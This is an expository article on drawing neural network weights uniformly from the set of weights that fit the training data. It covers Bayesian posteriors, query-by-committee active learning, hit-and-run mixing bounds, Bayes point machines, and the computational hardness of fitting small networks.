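# Sampling neural networks uniformly from those that fit the data

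## What a uniform draw from the version space means

A neural network computes a function that depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the network reproduces a collection of labelled examples. Most modern networks have far more weights than training examples, so a huge number of weight settings reproduce the examples equally well but can give different answers on other inputs. Ordinary training returns one of these settings, and which one depends on the random starting point and the training procedure. The procedure tends to reach some fitting networks much more often than others, which researchers call its implicit bias.

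Uniform sampling would remove that tilt by giving every setting that fits the data the same chance of being drawn. A computer can do this exactly for very small problems, but nobody knows an efficient method with a guarantee for general networks. In practice, people use substitutes whose relation to a uniform draw is often unclear. Judging a substitute requires a precise target, and defining "uniform" involves several choices.

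### The version space and the Bayesian posterior

Fix an architecture, and write $f_\theta$ for the function that the network computes when its weights are $\theta$, a list of numbers from some allowed set $\Theta$. The training set $S$ consists of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The version space is the set of all weight settings that get every label right:

$$V(S) = \{\theta \in \Theta : f_\theta(x_i) = y_i \text{ for all } i\}$$

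Adding an example to $S$ can only remove weight settings from $V(S)$. In a uniform draw, the chance of landing in any part of $V(S)$ is proportional to the volume of that part, or to the number of settings in it if the weights take only finitely many values.

This distribution is also what Bayesian statistics prescribes under two assumptions. Suppose that before seeing any labels we treat all settings in $\Theta$ as equally likely (a uniform prior), and suppose that the labels contain no noise. Then the probability of the observed labels given $\theta$ is 1 if $f_\theta$ reproduces all of them and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior $p(\theta)$ by this 1 or 0 and divides by a normalising constant:

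$$p(\theta \mid S) = \frac{p(\theta)\,\mathbf{1}[\theta \in V(S)]}{P(S)}, \qquad P(S) = \int_{V(S)} p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

If $p$ is constant on $\Theta$, the posterior is constant on $V(S)$ and zero elsewhere, so it is the uniform distribution on the version space. Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2026) derive this for a single artificial neuron in *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron*. *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, a paper on active learning from the early 1990s, calls an algorithm that picks its hypothesis this way a "Gibbs learner", and the name is still used.

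The normalising constant $P(S)$ is the fraction of weight space that fits the data. It is also the probability that the prior assigned to the observed labels, which Bayesians call the evidence, and the chance that a network with randomly drawn weights fits the data. For a single neuron whose weight vector lies on a sphere, physicists call this fraction the Gardner volume, after Elizabeth Gardner, who used it to work out how many patterns such a neuron can store. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) describes how the volume shrinks. With few patterns per weight, the fitting region is large and two random members usually have almost nothing in common. As patterns accumulate, the members become more alike, until they coincide at full capacity.

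The fraction is small well before that point. For random patterns below capacity, *Pattern capacity of a single quantum perceptron* (2021) gives it as roughly $e^{-FN}$, where $N$ is the number of weights and $F$ depends on the number of patterns per weight. When the labels come from a rule that was itself drawn from the prior, Benatti and colleagues note that each label can lower the average logarithm of the fraction by at most $\ln 2$, i.e. a factor of two, because a binary label carries at most one bit.

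The assumption that the labels are noise-free also matters. If the same input appears twice with different labels, $V(S)$ is empty and there is nothing to draw from. If a label is wrong, every network drawn from $V(S)$ reproduces the mistake.

### What "uniform" leaves open

No uniform distribution exists over an unbounded set of weights, because any constant density on an infinite space integrates to infinity. Researchers therefore restrict the weights or use a non-uniform distribution. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) confines each weight to the interval $[-M, M]$. Physicists studying single neurons fix the length of the weight vector, so it lies on a sphere. Others draw each weight from a Gaussian, usually with a spread scaled to the layer's width. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) does this in part of its analysis.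 A draw with a Gaussian prior is no longer literally uniform, but the settings that fit the data keep the relative densities they had under the prior.

For a single neuron that outputs the sign of a weighted sum, only the direction of the weight vector affects the output. A sphere and a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction give the same distribution over directions, so choosing between them makes no difference. A box gives a somewhat different distribution because a cube extends further towards its corners.

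Volumes are harder to compare in deeper networks. Many of these networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. Multiplying $z$ by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha$, so we can multiply one layer's weights by $\alpha$ and divide the next layer's by $\alpha$ without changing the network's function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) shows that if the two layers have $n_1$ and $n_2$ weights, this rescaling multiplies the volume of any small region by $\alpha^{n_1 - n_2}$. When $n_1 \neq n_2$, we can make a region of nearly constant loss as large as we like by pushing $\alpha$ towards infinity or zero. When $n_1 = n_2$, the volume stays the same, but repeated rescaling produces infinitely many non-overlapping copies of the region. In both cases, every minimum in which neither layer is entirely zero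 sits in a connected region of infinite volume where the loss barely changes. We therefore can't say which of two such regions is larger without first choosing a bound on the weights or a prior over them.

And the answer then depends on the choice. Take the smallest possible case, $f(x) = b \max(0, ax)$, with two weights and one training example, $x = -1$ with label 0. Every setting with $a \geq 0$ fits. For positive $x$ the network is then a straight line with slope $ab$, about which the example gives no information at all. How probable is a slope near 1, relative to a slope near 4? In a box $[-M, M]$ the density of a positive slope $s$ is proportional to $\ln(M^2/s)$, and similar short calculations cover the other priors:

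| Prior over $(a, b)$ | Density at slope 1 divided by density at slope 4 |
|---|---|
| Uniform in a box, $M = 3$ | 2.7 |
| Uniform in a box, $M = 10$ | 1.4 |
| Standard Gaussian | 38 |
| Uniform on a circle of radius $\sqrt{10}$ | 0.6 |

The training data and the architecture are the same in every row. On the circle, the steeper slope is the more probable one.

Another problem is that $P(S)$ can be zero in regression, even when some weights fit the data exactly. A classification label usually constrains the weights through an inequality (the score for the right class must exceed the others), and the weights that satisfy a set of strict inequalities typically fill a region with positive volume. A real-valued label imposes an equation instead. If the training example above were $x = 1$ with label 1, fitting it would require $a > 0$ and $ab = 1$. These weights form a curve with zero area, so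 a random draw would land on it with probability zero. The solutions in the earlier example had positive area only because a ReLU that has switched off outputs exactly 0 over a whole region of weight space.

The standard fix is to accept any setting whose training loss falls below a small threshold. Alexander and colleagues do this for regression, with a threshold $\epsilon_{\text{train}} > 0$ on the mean squared error. The Rashomon set, which contains the models whose loss is within a stated tolerance of a reference model's, relaxes exact fit in much the same way. Using a tolerance weights the settings unevenly. The strip of settings with $|ab - 1| < \epsilon$ is about $2\epsilon/\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$ wide, so it is around seven times as wide at $(1, 1)$ as at $(10, 0.1)$, even though both points compute the same function. Shrinking $\epsilon$ doesn't remove the imbalance, because the strip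 narrows by the same proportion everywhere.

### Uniform over weights is not uniform over functions

Most people who use a network care about its weights only because they determine its outputs. The parameter-function map takes each weight setting to the function the network computes with it. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines it formally as $\theta \mapsto f_\theta$. The map is many-to-one, and some functions correspond to many more weight settings than others.

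The effect appears even in a single unit with nine possible weight settings. The unit outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > 0.5$ and 0 otherwise, with each weight equal to −1, 0 or 1 and each input equal to 0 or 1. Suppose the training set contains one example, in which the input (1,1) has label 0. Fitting it requires $w_1 + w_2 \leq 0.5$, which eliminates the weight settings (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The remaining six settings compute only three different functions.

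| Function | Settings $(w_1, w_2)$ | Probability, uniform over weights | Probability, uniform over functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | (−1,−1), (−1,0), (0,−1), (0,0) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 only on input (0,1) | (−1,1) | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 1 only on input (1,0) | (1,−1) | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The two kinds of uniform draw lead to different predictions. The unit outputs 1 on the unseen input (1,0) with probability 1/6 if we draw weights uniformly and 1/3 if we draw functions uniformly.

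In larger networks the imbalance is enormous. Valle Pérez and colleagues took a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one binary output, drew its weights at random up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function appeared. There are $2^{128}$ possible functions on seven binary inputs, and they checked that the network can express almost all of them. A function's probability was inversely proportional to its rank, which implies that the most probable function is about 39 orders of magnitude more likely than the least probable. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws can directly show at most about ten orders of magnitude. The frequent functions were the simple ones, with simplicity measured by how much the list of a function's outputs can be compressed.

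They also tried Gaussian weights and weights drawn uniformly from a hypercube, at several scales, and found that this had very little effect on the overall curve of probability against rank. That is somewhat reassuring after the two-weight example, but individual functions could change rank without changing the curve. *Neural Redshift* (2024), a later study of networks with random weights, adds a qualification about simplicity. It reports that random weights produce functions of a characteristic complexity that the architecture determines, and that this complexity happens to be low for ReLU networks.

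Conditioning on training data preserves this imbalance among the functions that fit the data. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that random weights compute the function $f$, and $P(S)$ the probability that they fit the training data $S$. A uniform draw from the version space then computes $f$ with probability $P(f)/P(S)$ if $f$ fits the data, and with probability zero otherwise. So conditioning doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of two fitting functions.

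Drawing uniformly over functions would be useless for a network that can express every Boolean function. Among all the functions that agree with the training set, exactly half output 1 on any given unseen input and half output 0, so a uniform draw is a coin flip everywhere outside the training data. Any ability to generalise has to come from some functions taking up more volume in weight space than others. For this reason, "uniform" below means uniform over weights, unless the text says otherwise.

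### Why people want such draws

The oldest use is in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. Suppose the algorithm must locate a threshold between 0 and 1, and each label reveals whether a chosen point lies above or below it. The version space is the interval of thresholds still possible. After 20 randomly placed points, its expected length is 2/22, or about 0.09. If the algorithm always asks about the midpoint, 20 labels reduce the length to about one millionth. The "midpoint" of a neural network's version space can't be located directly, but random draws offer a way to approximate it.

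This is the idea behind *Query by committee* (1992), in which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky train several "students" on the same data and request a label for the input on which they disagree most. They analysed the threshold game and a single neuron learning to imitate another, and found that the error falls exponentially with the number of queries. The two-member version, as described in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011), takes a random unlabelled input, draws two hypotheses from the version space, and requests the label if their answers differ. In the nine-setting example, this procedure never queries (0,0) or (1,1), where all six remaining settings agree. When the input is (1,0), it requests the label with probability 5/18. A label of 1 would leave one setting, and a label of 0 would leave five.

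The theory depends on uniform draws. *Large deviations for the perceptron model and consequences for active learning* (2019) notes that the committee's queries cut the volume of the version space exactly in half only if the sampling is uniform, the committee is infinitely large and the supply of inputs is unlimited. Its experiments use ordinary training runs from random starting points instead of uniform draws.

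Halving the volume also may not be the right aim for deep networks. In *Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Liu, Chiotellis and colleagues (2020) compared queries that remove the largest expected share of the version space with queries that reduce the average disagreement among the remaining networks. With 3,000 labels from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the volume-removing rule reached 64.1% test accuracy, random selection 85.6%, and the disagreement-reducing rule 86.4%. Their explanation is that a version space can lose most of its volume and still contain networks that differ greatly. That seems plausible, but they sampled the version space with committees of 20 networks trained from scratch, and the sampling, rather than the rule, may have caused some of the failure.

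A second reason to draw uniformly is to measure how uncertain a prediction is. If 95% of draws give an input the same label, the training data and the prior nearly determine that label, while an even split means they leave it undetermined. This measure is exactly right if the true rule was itself drawn from the prior. Given the training data, the true rule then has the same distribution as a fresh draw from the version space, so we can swap one for the other in any average. The expected predictive disagreement, which is the share of new inputs on which two independent draws give different outputs, therefore equals the expected error of a single draw. One could then estimate a network's error without test labels.

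The equality holds even when the draws predict poorly. Benatti and colleagues study a neuron whose output flips periodically as its weighted sum increases. At one setting of the frequency, with slightly fewer than 3.21 examples per weight, a typical draw fits all the training data but is wrong on 49.999% of new inputs. With slightly more than 3.21, the error drops to 19%. These figures come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is usually accurate but not rigorous. Below the threshold, two independent draws would disagree about half the time, which matches their error rate. This match isn't guaranteed for real data, such as labeled photographs, because the labels weren't assigned by a network with random weights. The disagreement among uniform draws then reflects the prior as well as the data, and it can understate the error if the prior gives little weight to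 anything resembling the truth.

The remaining use of a uniform draw is to study why trained networks generalise well. The reason may be the architecture, if most of the settings that fit the data generalise well, or the optimiser, if it finds unusually good settings among many poor ones. A uniform draw involves no optimiser, so comparing it with a trained network separates the two explanations. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) attributes the volume hypothesis to Chiang and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 that the architecture is mainly responsible, because settings that generalise well occupy much more of the fitting volume than settings that don't.

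Theory supports the claim that a uniform draw generalises in some cases and refutes it in others. Madhow and Wang prove that if a small ReLU network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can explain the data, then a uniform draw from the fitting networks of width $W$ and depth $D$ has an error of order at most $wdWD/n$, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that such draws can still generalise when some labels are corrupt. The bound grows with $W$, so it gives no guarantee for very wide networks trained on little data. Alexander and colleagues studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a deep network. They proved that, with certain activations, a random setting of the weights that fits the data becomes no better than one drawn without looking at the data as width increases. In the linear case with a normalised Gaussian prior, greater depth instead improves generalisation, which eventually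 becomes perfect.

Pakman and colleagues directly compared random draws with gradient descent for networks with around 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, on small sets of images. They estimated the number of weight settings at each combination of training and test accuracy, and took the most common test accuracy among settings that fit the training data perfectly as the result of a random draw. For their base network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a typical fit to 30 examples got 28.5% of test images right, against 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 examples the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. They conclude that the optimiser's advantage generally shrinks as data accumulate. The gap in percentage points does shrink, but the ratio of errors doesn't always. The random fit made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many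 with 600. Against stochastic gradient descent, which uses small batches of examples at each step, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4.

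## A single neuron: the case with a guarantee

For a single neuron with continuous weights, there is an efficient way to sample from the version space, and the samples are provably close to uniform. The proof relies on the shape of the version space, which is unusually simple in this case.

Take a neuron that outputs +1 if the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of its inputs is positive and −1 otherwise. (A nonzero threshold is equivalent to an extra weight on an input that always equals 1.) The neuron gets the example $(x_i, y_i)$ right when $y_i(w \cdot x_i) > 0$. Since the data are fixed and the weights are unknown, each training example gives a linear inequality in the weights. The weight vectors that satisfy it are those on one side of a flat boundary through the origin.

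The version space is what remains after all these cuts. If two weight vectors satisfy an inequality, so does every point on the straight line between them, because the weighted sum changes linearly along the line and can't dip below zero in the middle. The version space is therefore convex. It is also a cone, because multiplying $w$ by a positive number never changes the sign of the output. A cone is infinitely large, so we also require $\|w\| \leq 1$, which leaves a bounded convex body:

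$$V(S) = \{w : \|w\| \leq 1 \text{ and } y_i(w \cdot x_i) > 0 \text{ for all } i\}$$

The bound is harmless here, but the weights must be continuous. If each could only be +1 or −1, the candidates would be isolated points, and the method below would have no line segments to move along.

### Hit-and-run

Linear programming finds one point of $V(S)$, or reports that none exists, in polynomial time. From there we can use hit-and-run, a random walk that Lovász and Vempala (2005), in *Hit-and-Run from a Corner*, credit to Smith. Each step goes as follows:

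1. Pick a direction $v$ uniformly at random.
2. Find the segment of the line through the current point $w$, in direction $v$, that lies inside the body.
3. Move to a uniformly random point on that segment.

Finding the segment takes little computation. The line $w + tv$ crosses example $i$'s boundary at $t_i = -(w \cdot x_i)/(v \cdot x_i)$. The segment ends at the nearest crossing on each side of $w$, or where the line leaves the unit ball if that comes sooner.

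Suppose the training set contains the inputs (0, 1) and (1, −1), both with label +1. Fitting both requires $w_2 > 0$ and $w_1 > w_2$, so $V(S)$ is a 45-degree slice of the unit disc. If the walk is at $w = (0.6, 0.2)$ and the random direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the line crosses the first boundary at $t = -0.25$ and the second at $t = 2$. It leaves the disc at $t \approx 0.41$, before reaching the second boundary, so the segment runs from $t = -0.25$ to $t \approx 0.41$. If the uniform draw gives $t = 0.21$, the walk moves to about (0.73, 0.37).

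Both points fit the training data, but they give different labels to the new input (1, −2.5). Its weighted sum is 0.1 at the old point and about −0.19 at the new one. A uniform draw from the slice would label this input −1 with probability 52%, because about 23.2 of the slice's 45 degrees give that label.

The walk's limiting distribution is uniform because each step preserves uniformity. The probability density of a move from one point to another depends only on the distance between them and the length of the chord through them, so it is the same for the return move. If the current point is uniformly distributed, as much probability therefore flows from any region A to any region B as flows back, and the distribution stays uniform.

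### How many steps are enough

*A Random Polynomial Time Algorithm for Approximating the Volume of Convex Bodies* (Dyer, Frieze and Kannan, 1991) showed that a random walk can sample almost uniformly from a convex body in polynomial time. The algorithm needs only a membership oracle, a procedure that checks whether a given point is inside the body. For a neuron, that means checking whether the weights fit the training data. *Random Walks in a Convex Body and an Improved Volume Algorithm* describes the walk as moving over a grid of points in the body and stopping after a large but polynomial number of steps.

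Hit-and-run needs no grid. Suppose the body has $d$ dimensions, contains a ball of radius $r$ and fits inside a ball of radius $R$. In *Hit-and-run mixes fast*, Lovász (1999) proved that about $d^2R^2/r^2$ steps suffice, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that this dependence on $d$, $R$ and $r$ is the best possible. His result assumes a warm start, meaning that the starting point is drawn from a density that is everywhere at most a fixed multiple $M$ of the uniform density. A single known point doesn't qualify for any $M$. *Faster logconcave sampling from a cold start in high dimension* (2025) describes one way to produce a warm start, which is to sample from a narrow Gaussian inside the body and widen it in stages, so that each stage provides a warm start for the next.

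Lovász and Vempala then proved that hit-and-run also mixes quickly from any interior point. Their main theorem says that after

$$m > 10^{10}\,\frac{d^2R^2}{r^2}\,\ln\frac{M}{\varepsilon}$$

steps, the probability of any event differs from its probability under a uniform draw by less than $\varepsilon$. Starting from one point at distance $\delta$ from the boundary, the corresponding number is $10^{11}\,d^3\,(R^2/r^2)\ln(R/\delta\varepsilon)$.

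The ball walk, another random walk for convex bodies, has no such guarantee. It proposes a random point in a small ball around the current one and stays put if that point is outside the body. At the corner of a $d$-dimensional cube, only one proposal in $2^d$ lands inside, which for $d = 30$ is about one in a billion. A neuron's version space also has a corner at the origin, which gets sharper as examples narrow the cone. Hit-and-run also takes tiny steps when it starts near a sharp corner, but it drifts away and its steps soon get longer.

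The proof rules out bottlenecks. The walk's conductance, $\phi$, is the lowest probability, over all splits of the body into two parts, that one step from a uniformly random point in the smaller part crosses into the other. From a warm start, the mixing time is at most of order $1/\phi^2$, up to a logarithm. Lovász and Vempala show that $\phi$ is at least of order $r/(dR)$. They need convexity for this, because a convex body can't consist of two large chambers with only a narrow passage between them.

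The ratio $R/r$ can still be large. If the slice in the example were one degree wide instead of 45, $R/r$ would be about 58 and the factor $R^2/r^2$ about 3,300. Rounding fixes this by changing coordinates linearly so that the body becomes about equally wide in every direction. A linear map multiplies all volumes by the same factor, so undoing it turns a uniform draw from the rounded body into a uniform draw from the original. In a well-rounded body, Lovász and Vempala's bounds become roughly $d^3$ steps from a warm start and $d^4$ from a single point.

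*Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* (Zhang, 2026) has since reduced the warm-start figure to $d^2$, again up to logarithms, for bodies whose uniform distribution has equal variance in every direction. Rounding also requires membership checks, and *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding* (2026) attributes to Jia, Laddha, Lee and Vempala a general bound of about $d^{7/2}$ checks, which is more than the walk then needs.

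All of this takes polynomial time, but the constants are enormous. With $d = 15$ and $R/r = 4$, Lovász and Vempala's theorem gives a worst-case bound of $3.6 \times 10^{13}$ steps, multiplied by the logarithmic factor. People who use hit-and-run stop much earlier.

### Query by committee for linear and kernel classifiers

Hit-and-run made query by committee practical. *Query By Committee Made Real* (Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby, 2005) reports that nobody had implemented the original algorithm as designed, because every known way of sampling the version space took unreasonably long. The dimension of the version space equals the number of input features, which is often in the thousands.

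They were able to reduce the dimension because the committee only has to vote on one candidate input at a time. Suppose the algorithm has $k$ labelled inputs and one candidate. Any part of $w$ at right angles to all $k + 1$ inputs contributes nothing to their weighted sums, so we can drop it and sample from the slice of the version space that these inputs span. This changes the distribution of the length of $w$, but its direction within the slice has the same distribution as before, because a ball looks the same from every direction. The votes depend only on direction, so their probabilities don't change. The walk now takes place in at most $k + 1$ dimensions, however many features the inputs have.

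The same trick extends the method to kernel classifiers, which are linear classifiers that act on transformed inputs. These inputs may have infinitely many coordinates, but the reduced walk needs only their inner products, which a kernel function gives without computing the coordinates. Every $w$ in the slice is a weighted combination of the $k + 1$ inputs. Drawing its coefficients uniformly would not make $w$ uniform, since the inputs aren't at right angles to each other, so Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues first compute a perpendicular basis and then run hit-and-run on the coefficients in that basis.

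In an artificial task with a linear rule in 15 dimensions, the committee method had an error rate of about 0.7% after 120 labels. A support vector machine (SVM), which chooses the separating boundary with the widest margin, had an error rate of about 6% with the same number of labels, but it did not select which examples were labeled. The second task was to tell male from female faces in photographs of 5,100 pixels. With 140 labels, the committee method's error rate was on average 3.6 percentage points lower than the SVM's. An SVM trained on the photographs the committee method chose had an error rate between the two, so the choice of photographs seems to explain only part of the gain. The rest would come from the final classifier, which was a random draw from the version space.

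These draws came without a guarantee, though. Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues ran between about 200 and 2,000 steps. After 140 labels the body can have 141 dimensions, so the $d^2$ factor in the bound is already about 20,000, before constants. They say hit-and-run mixes much faster in practice than the bounds suggest. That may be true, but good test accuracy is weak evidence for it, because query by committee may work well even with rough sampling.

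For larger committees, running many proper samplers quickly becomes infeasible, even for one neuron. *Large deviations for the perceptron model and consequences for active learning* therefore used ordinary training runs for its committee, and checked only that the members were reasonably spread out.

### Billiards and the Bayes point

Another way to explore the version space is to bounce a billiard ball around inside it. Ruján did this in *Playing Billiard in Version Space* (1997) to find a single good neuron rather than a collection of samples. If the true rule came from the prior, the most accurate prediction on average is a majority vote of the whole version space, with each region's vote weighted by its volume. Usually no single neuron matches all of these votes. The neuron that comes closest is the Bayes point, and the centre of mass of the version space is normally a good approximation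 to it.

Ruján's ball travels in a straight line to the nearest boundary and reflects. The average position along its path estimates the centre of mass. With the same two training examples, starting point and direction as before, but without the unit disc, the ball hits the boundary $w_1 = w_2$ at (1.8, 1.8) and leaves in direction (0.8, 0.6). No boundary lies ahead of it, so it would travel along the open cone forever. When this happens, Ruján's program restarts the ball from a central point in a new random direction.

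The estimate is correct if the billiard is ergodic, meaning that a long path spends time in each region in proportion to the region's volume. Not every convex table has this property. In an ellipse, a ball that starts close to the wall and moves along it never reaches the centre. Ruján knew of no general theorem for convex bodies with flat sides, but he thought their billiards were unlikely to be non-ergodic except in very symmetric cases. In a two-dimensional test, his estimates converged to the centre of mass over a million bounces.

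In distinguishing rocks from mines by sonar, the billiard classified 83.4% of test examples correctly, compared with 77.5% for the neuron with the widest margin. The test set had only about 104 examples, so the difference is about six of them. When Ruján swapped the training and test sets, accuracy fell to 73.3%.

Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell (2001), in *Bayes Point Machines*, ran the billiard with kernels. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of training examples (Herbrich and Graepel, 2000, *Large Scale Bayes Point Machines*), so the 2001 paper also tries a substitute that needs less computation. This method trains a neuron repeatedly with the perceptron algorithm, which adjusts the weights after each mistake, and shuffles the examples each time. Different orders can lead to different members of the version space.

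To test the substitute, Herbrich and colleagues used 188 images of the digits 1 and 2 to compare 1,000 shuffled training runs with 1,000 draws from a much slower sampler. The test errors had similarly shaped distributions. But two sets of neurons can have similar error rates and still come from different parts of the version space, so this doesn't show that the shuffled runs sampled it uniformly.

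Sampling may not be necessary if you only want the Bayes point. Minka's *Expectation Propagation for approximate Bayesian inference* (2001) approximates the posterior with a Gaussian. On four standard datasets, this approximation predicted at least as well as 500 iterations of the billiard, the slowest of the methods he compared.

### Sampling labelings instead of weights

Wu and Santhanam (2019), in *Almost Uniform Sampling From Neural Networks*, present an algorithm for networks with many neurons and any number of layers, but it solves a different problem and so does not remove the restriction to one neuron. It takes $n$ inputs without labels and draws from all the labelings that the network could give them.

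For a single neuron, each input defines one flat boundary in weight space, and these boundaries divide the space into chambers. Each chamber contains all the weights that give one particular labeling. The two inputs in the running example create four chambers, with angles of 45, 135, 45 and 135 degrees. Random weights land in them with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 3/8, whereas Wu and Santhanam want each chamber to have probability 1/4.

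Their walk repeatedly crosses a randomly chosen wall of the current chamber into the next one. Chambers with more walls would get more visits, so they add dummy stops until every chamber has the same number of connections. This makes the long-run distribution over labelings exactly uniform, but how long the walk takes to reach it is an open question. They prove a bound on the conductance in two dimensions and conjecture a polynomial one for higher dimensions, assuming that the boundaries are in general position (no special alignments).

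For networks of threshold neurons they use a recursive method. It picks one boundary at random, samples a chamber of the pattern that the other boundaries make on it, which is the same problem in one dimension fewer, and then steps off the boundary to a random side. The algorithm does this for every neuron in the first layer, computes that layer's outputs, and repeats the procedure for the next layer. It runs in polynomial time, and with $W$ weights, $k$ neurons and $n > W$ inputs, each achievable labeling appears with probability at least

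$$\left(\frac{W}{2enk}\right)^W$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. The network can produce at most $(enk/W)^W$ labelings. If it produced that many, a uniform draw would give each one a probability $2^W$ times higher than this guarantee, so "almost uniform" is a generous description for all but the smallest networks.

Sampling the version space would mean fixing the labels and drawing weights that produce them. Wu and Santhanam's algorithm doesn't fix the labels, so the training labels are just one of the labelings it might return. For a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output neuron (13 weights, including thresholds) and 50 training inputs, the guaranteed probability of getting the right labeling is about $10^{-25}$, though the actual probability may be much higher. Wu and Santhanam note that revealing every labeling would take on the order of $n^W \log n$ draws, which grows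 exponentially with the number of weights $W$. Even a draw with the right labels wouldn't be uniform over the weights that produce them, because the recursion doesn't weight regions by volume.

### One product of weights

With a single neuron, we could fix the labels and use hit-and-run to sample the matching chamber, because the chamber is convex. This stops working as soon as one weight multiplies another. For example, the network $f(x) = \text{sign}(uvx)$ passes its input through two weights in succession. It fits the single training example $x = 1$ with label +1 only when $u$ and $v$ have the same sign, so the version space is two opposite quadrants of the plane. This space is not convex, because the settings (3, 1) and (−1, −3) both fit, but their midpoint (1, −1) gives the wrong label.

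The two quadrants meet only at the origin, which doesn't fit the example. If hit-and-run follows a line from the current point until it first violates the constraint on each side, it never leaves the quadrant where it started, so the conductance between the quadrants is zero. We could instead find every piece of the line that fits the data and let the walk jump between pieces, but Lovász and Vempala's theorem wouldn't apply to that walk.

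Staying in one quadrant is harmless here because the settings $(u, v)$ and $(-u, -v)$ compute the same function, so either quadrant gives the correct distribution over functions. In a larger network, settings in separate pieces of the version space can compute different functions, and a walk that stays in one piece gives no information about the functions in the others or how much volume those pieces occupy.

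## Why no efficient guarantee is known for general networks

Hit-and-run fails when the version space has several pieces. Another algorithm might not, but there are broader reasons to doubt that any efficient method is guaranteed to work for every network. Finding even one network that fits the data is intractable in the worst case, assuming P ≠ NP, as most researchers do. This has little bearing on typical training sets, which large networks fit easily. But in at least one random model of a neuron, some algorithms quickly find weights that fit the data, while large families of algorithms provably can't sample such weights uniformly.

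### Fitting three neurons

A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the input. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for every problem in NP.

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of three neurons can fit a given training set. Each of the two hidden neurons outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and an output neuron combines their outputs. The proof turns a problem known to be hard, set splitting, into a training set. In set splitting, we are given a list of groups of people and must decide whether the people can be divided between two rooms so that no group is entirely in one room.

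The network has one binary input per person, and we assume for now that its output neuron outputs 1 only if both hidden neurons do. The training set contains the all-zero input, labeled 1; for each person, the input with a 1 only for that person, labeled 0; and for each group, the input with a 1 only for its members, labeled 1.

Both hidden neurons have to accept the all-zero input, so both thresholds are negative. At least one hidden neuron has to reject each person, and we put the person in that neuron's room. If one neuron rejects two people, its weights for both are at or below its negative threshold. The sum of those weights is then below the threshold, so the neuron also rejects the pair, and likewise any larger group of people it rejects individually. But every group in the data has label 1, so weights that fit the data can't put a whole group in one room. Conversely, any valid split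 gives weights that fit. Each neuron gets threshold −1/2, weight −1 for the people in its room, and weight $n$ for everyone else, where $n$ is the number of people.

With three people and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, we can put person 2 alone in a room. Two hidden neurons with weights (3, −1, 3) and (−1, 3, −1) then fit all six examples. If we add the group {1, 3}, no weights fit. Blum and Rivest add a few inputs and examples that force the output neuron to behave as we assumed.

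An efficient uniform sampler would solve this puzzle. We would build the training set, run the sampler and check whether the weights it returns fit. The check always fails if no weights fit, but if some do, a sampler whose output probabilities are within 10% of uniform passes at least 90% of the time. Every problem in NP would then have an efficient randomised algorithm. This would be true even if the sampler were guaranteed to work only on data that the network can fit, because we could stop it after its guaranteed running time and treat repeated failure as a "no".

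With unrestricted real weights, fitting can be even harder. One layer's weights multiply the next layer's, so fitting the data means solving polynomial equations and inequalities. Their solutions can be numbers like √2, which have no finite decimal expansion, so there may be no short proof of the kind that NP requires. The class ∃ℝ, named after the existential theory of the reals, consists of the problems that reduce to deciding whether such a system has a real solution. It contains NP and is probably larger.

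*Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proved that training is as hard as any problem in the class ∃ℝ, even for two-layer networks whose neurons output only their weighted sums. The proof relies on specially chosen connections between neurons. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) removed that restriction and proved the same for fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), the problem may be undecidable for some other activation functions, meaning there may be no algorithm that always answers correctly, however long it runs.

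These results are less directly relevant to sampling than Blum and Rivest's. Uniform sampling in regression needs a tolerance on the training loss, and even a small tolerance can make an unsolvable system solvable. Sampling networks of threshold neurons needs no tolerance, so the argument above applies to them.

### Sampling and counting

The set-splitting argument applies to any algorithm that finds fitting weights, however biased it is. A uniform sampler can also be used to estimate the number of members in the version space. If every weight is +1 or −1, the procedure is to draw many members, record how often the first weight takes its more common value, and fix it at that value. The same steps are repeated for each later weight, drawing only from the members that match the values already fixed, until one member remains. The product of the recorded shares estimates that member's share of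 the version space, so the size of the version space is about one divided by the product.

The same procedure works for the unit with nine possible weight settings, six of which fit its training example. Half of the six have $w_1 = -1$, and a third of those have $w_2 = 0$. Multiplying these fractions shows that 1/6 of the fitting settings have both values. Only one setting has both, so six settings fit.

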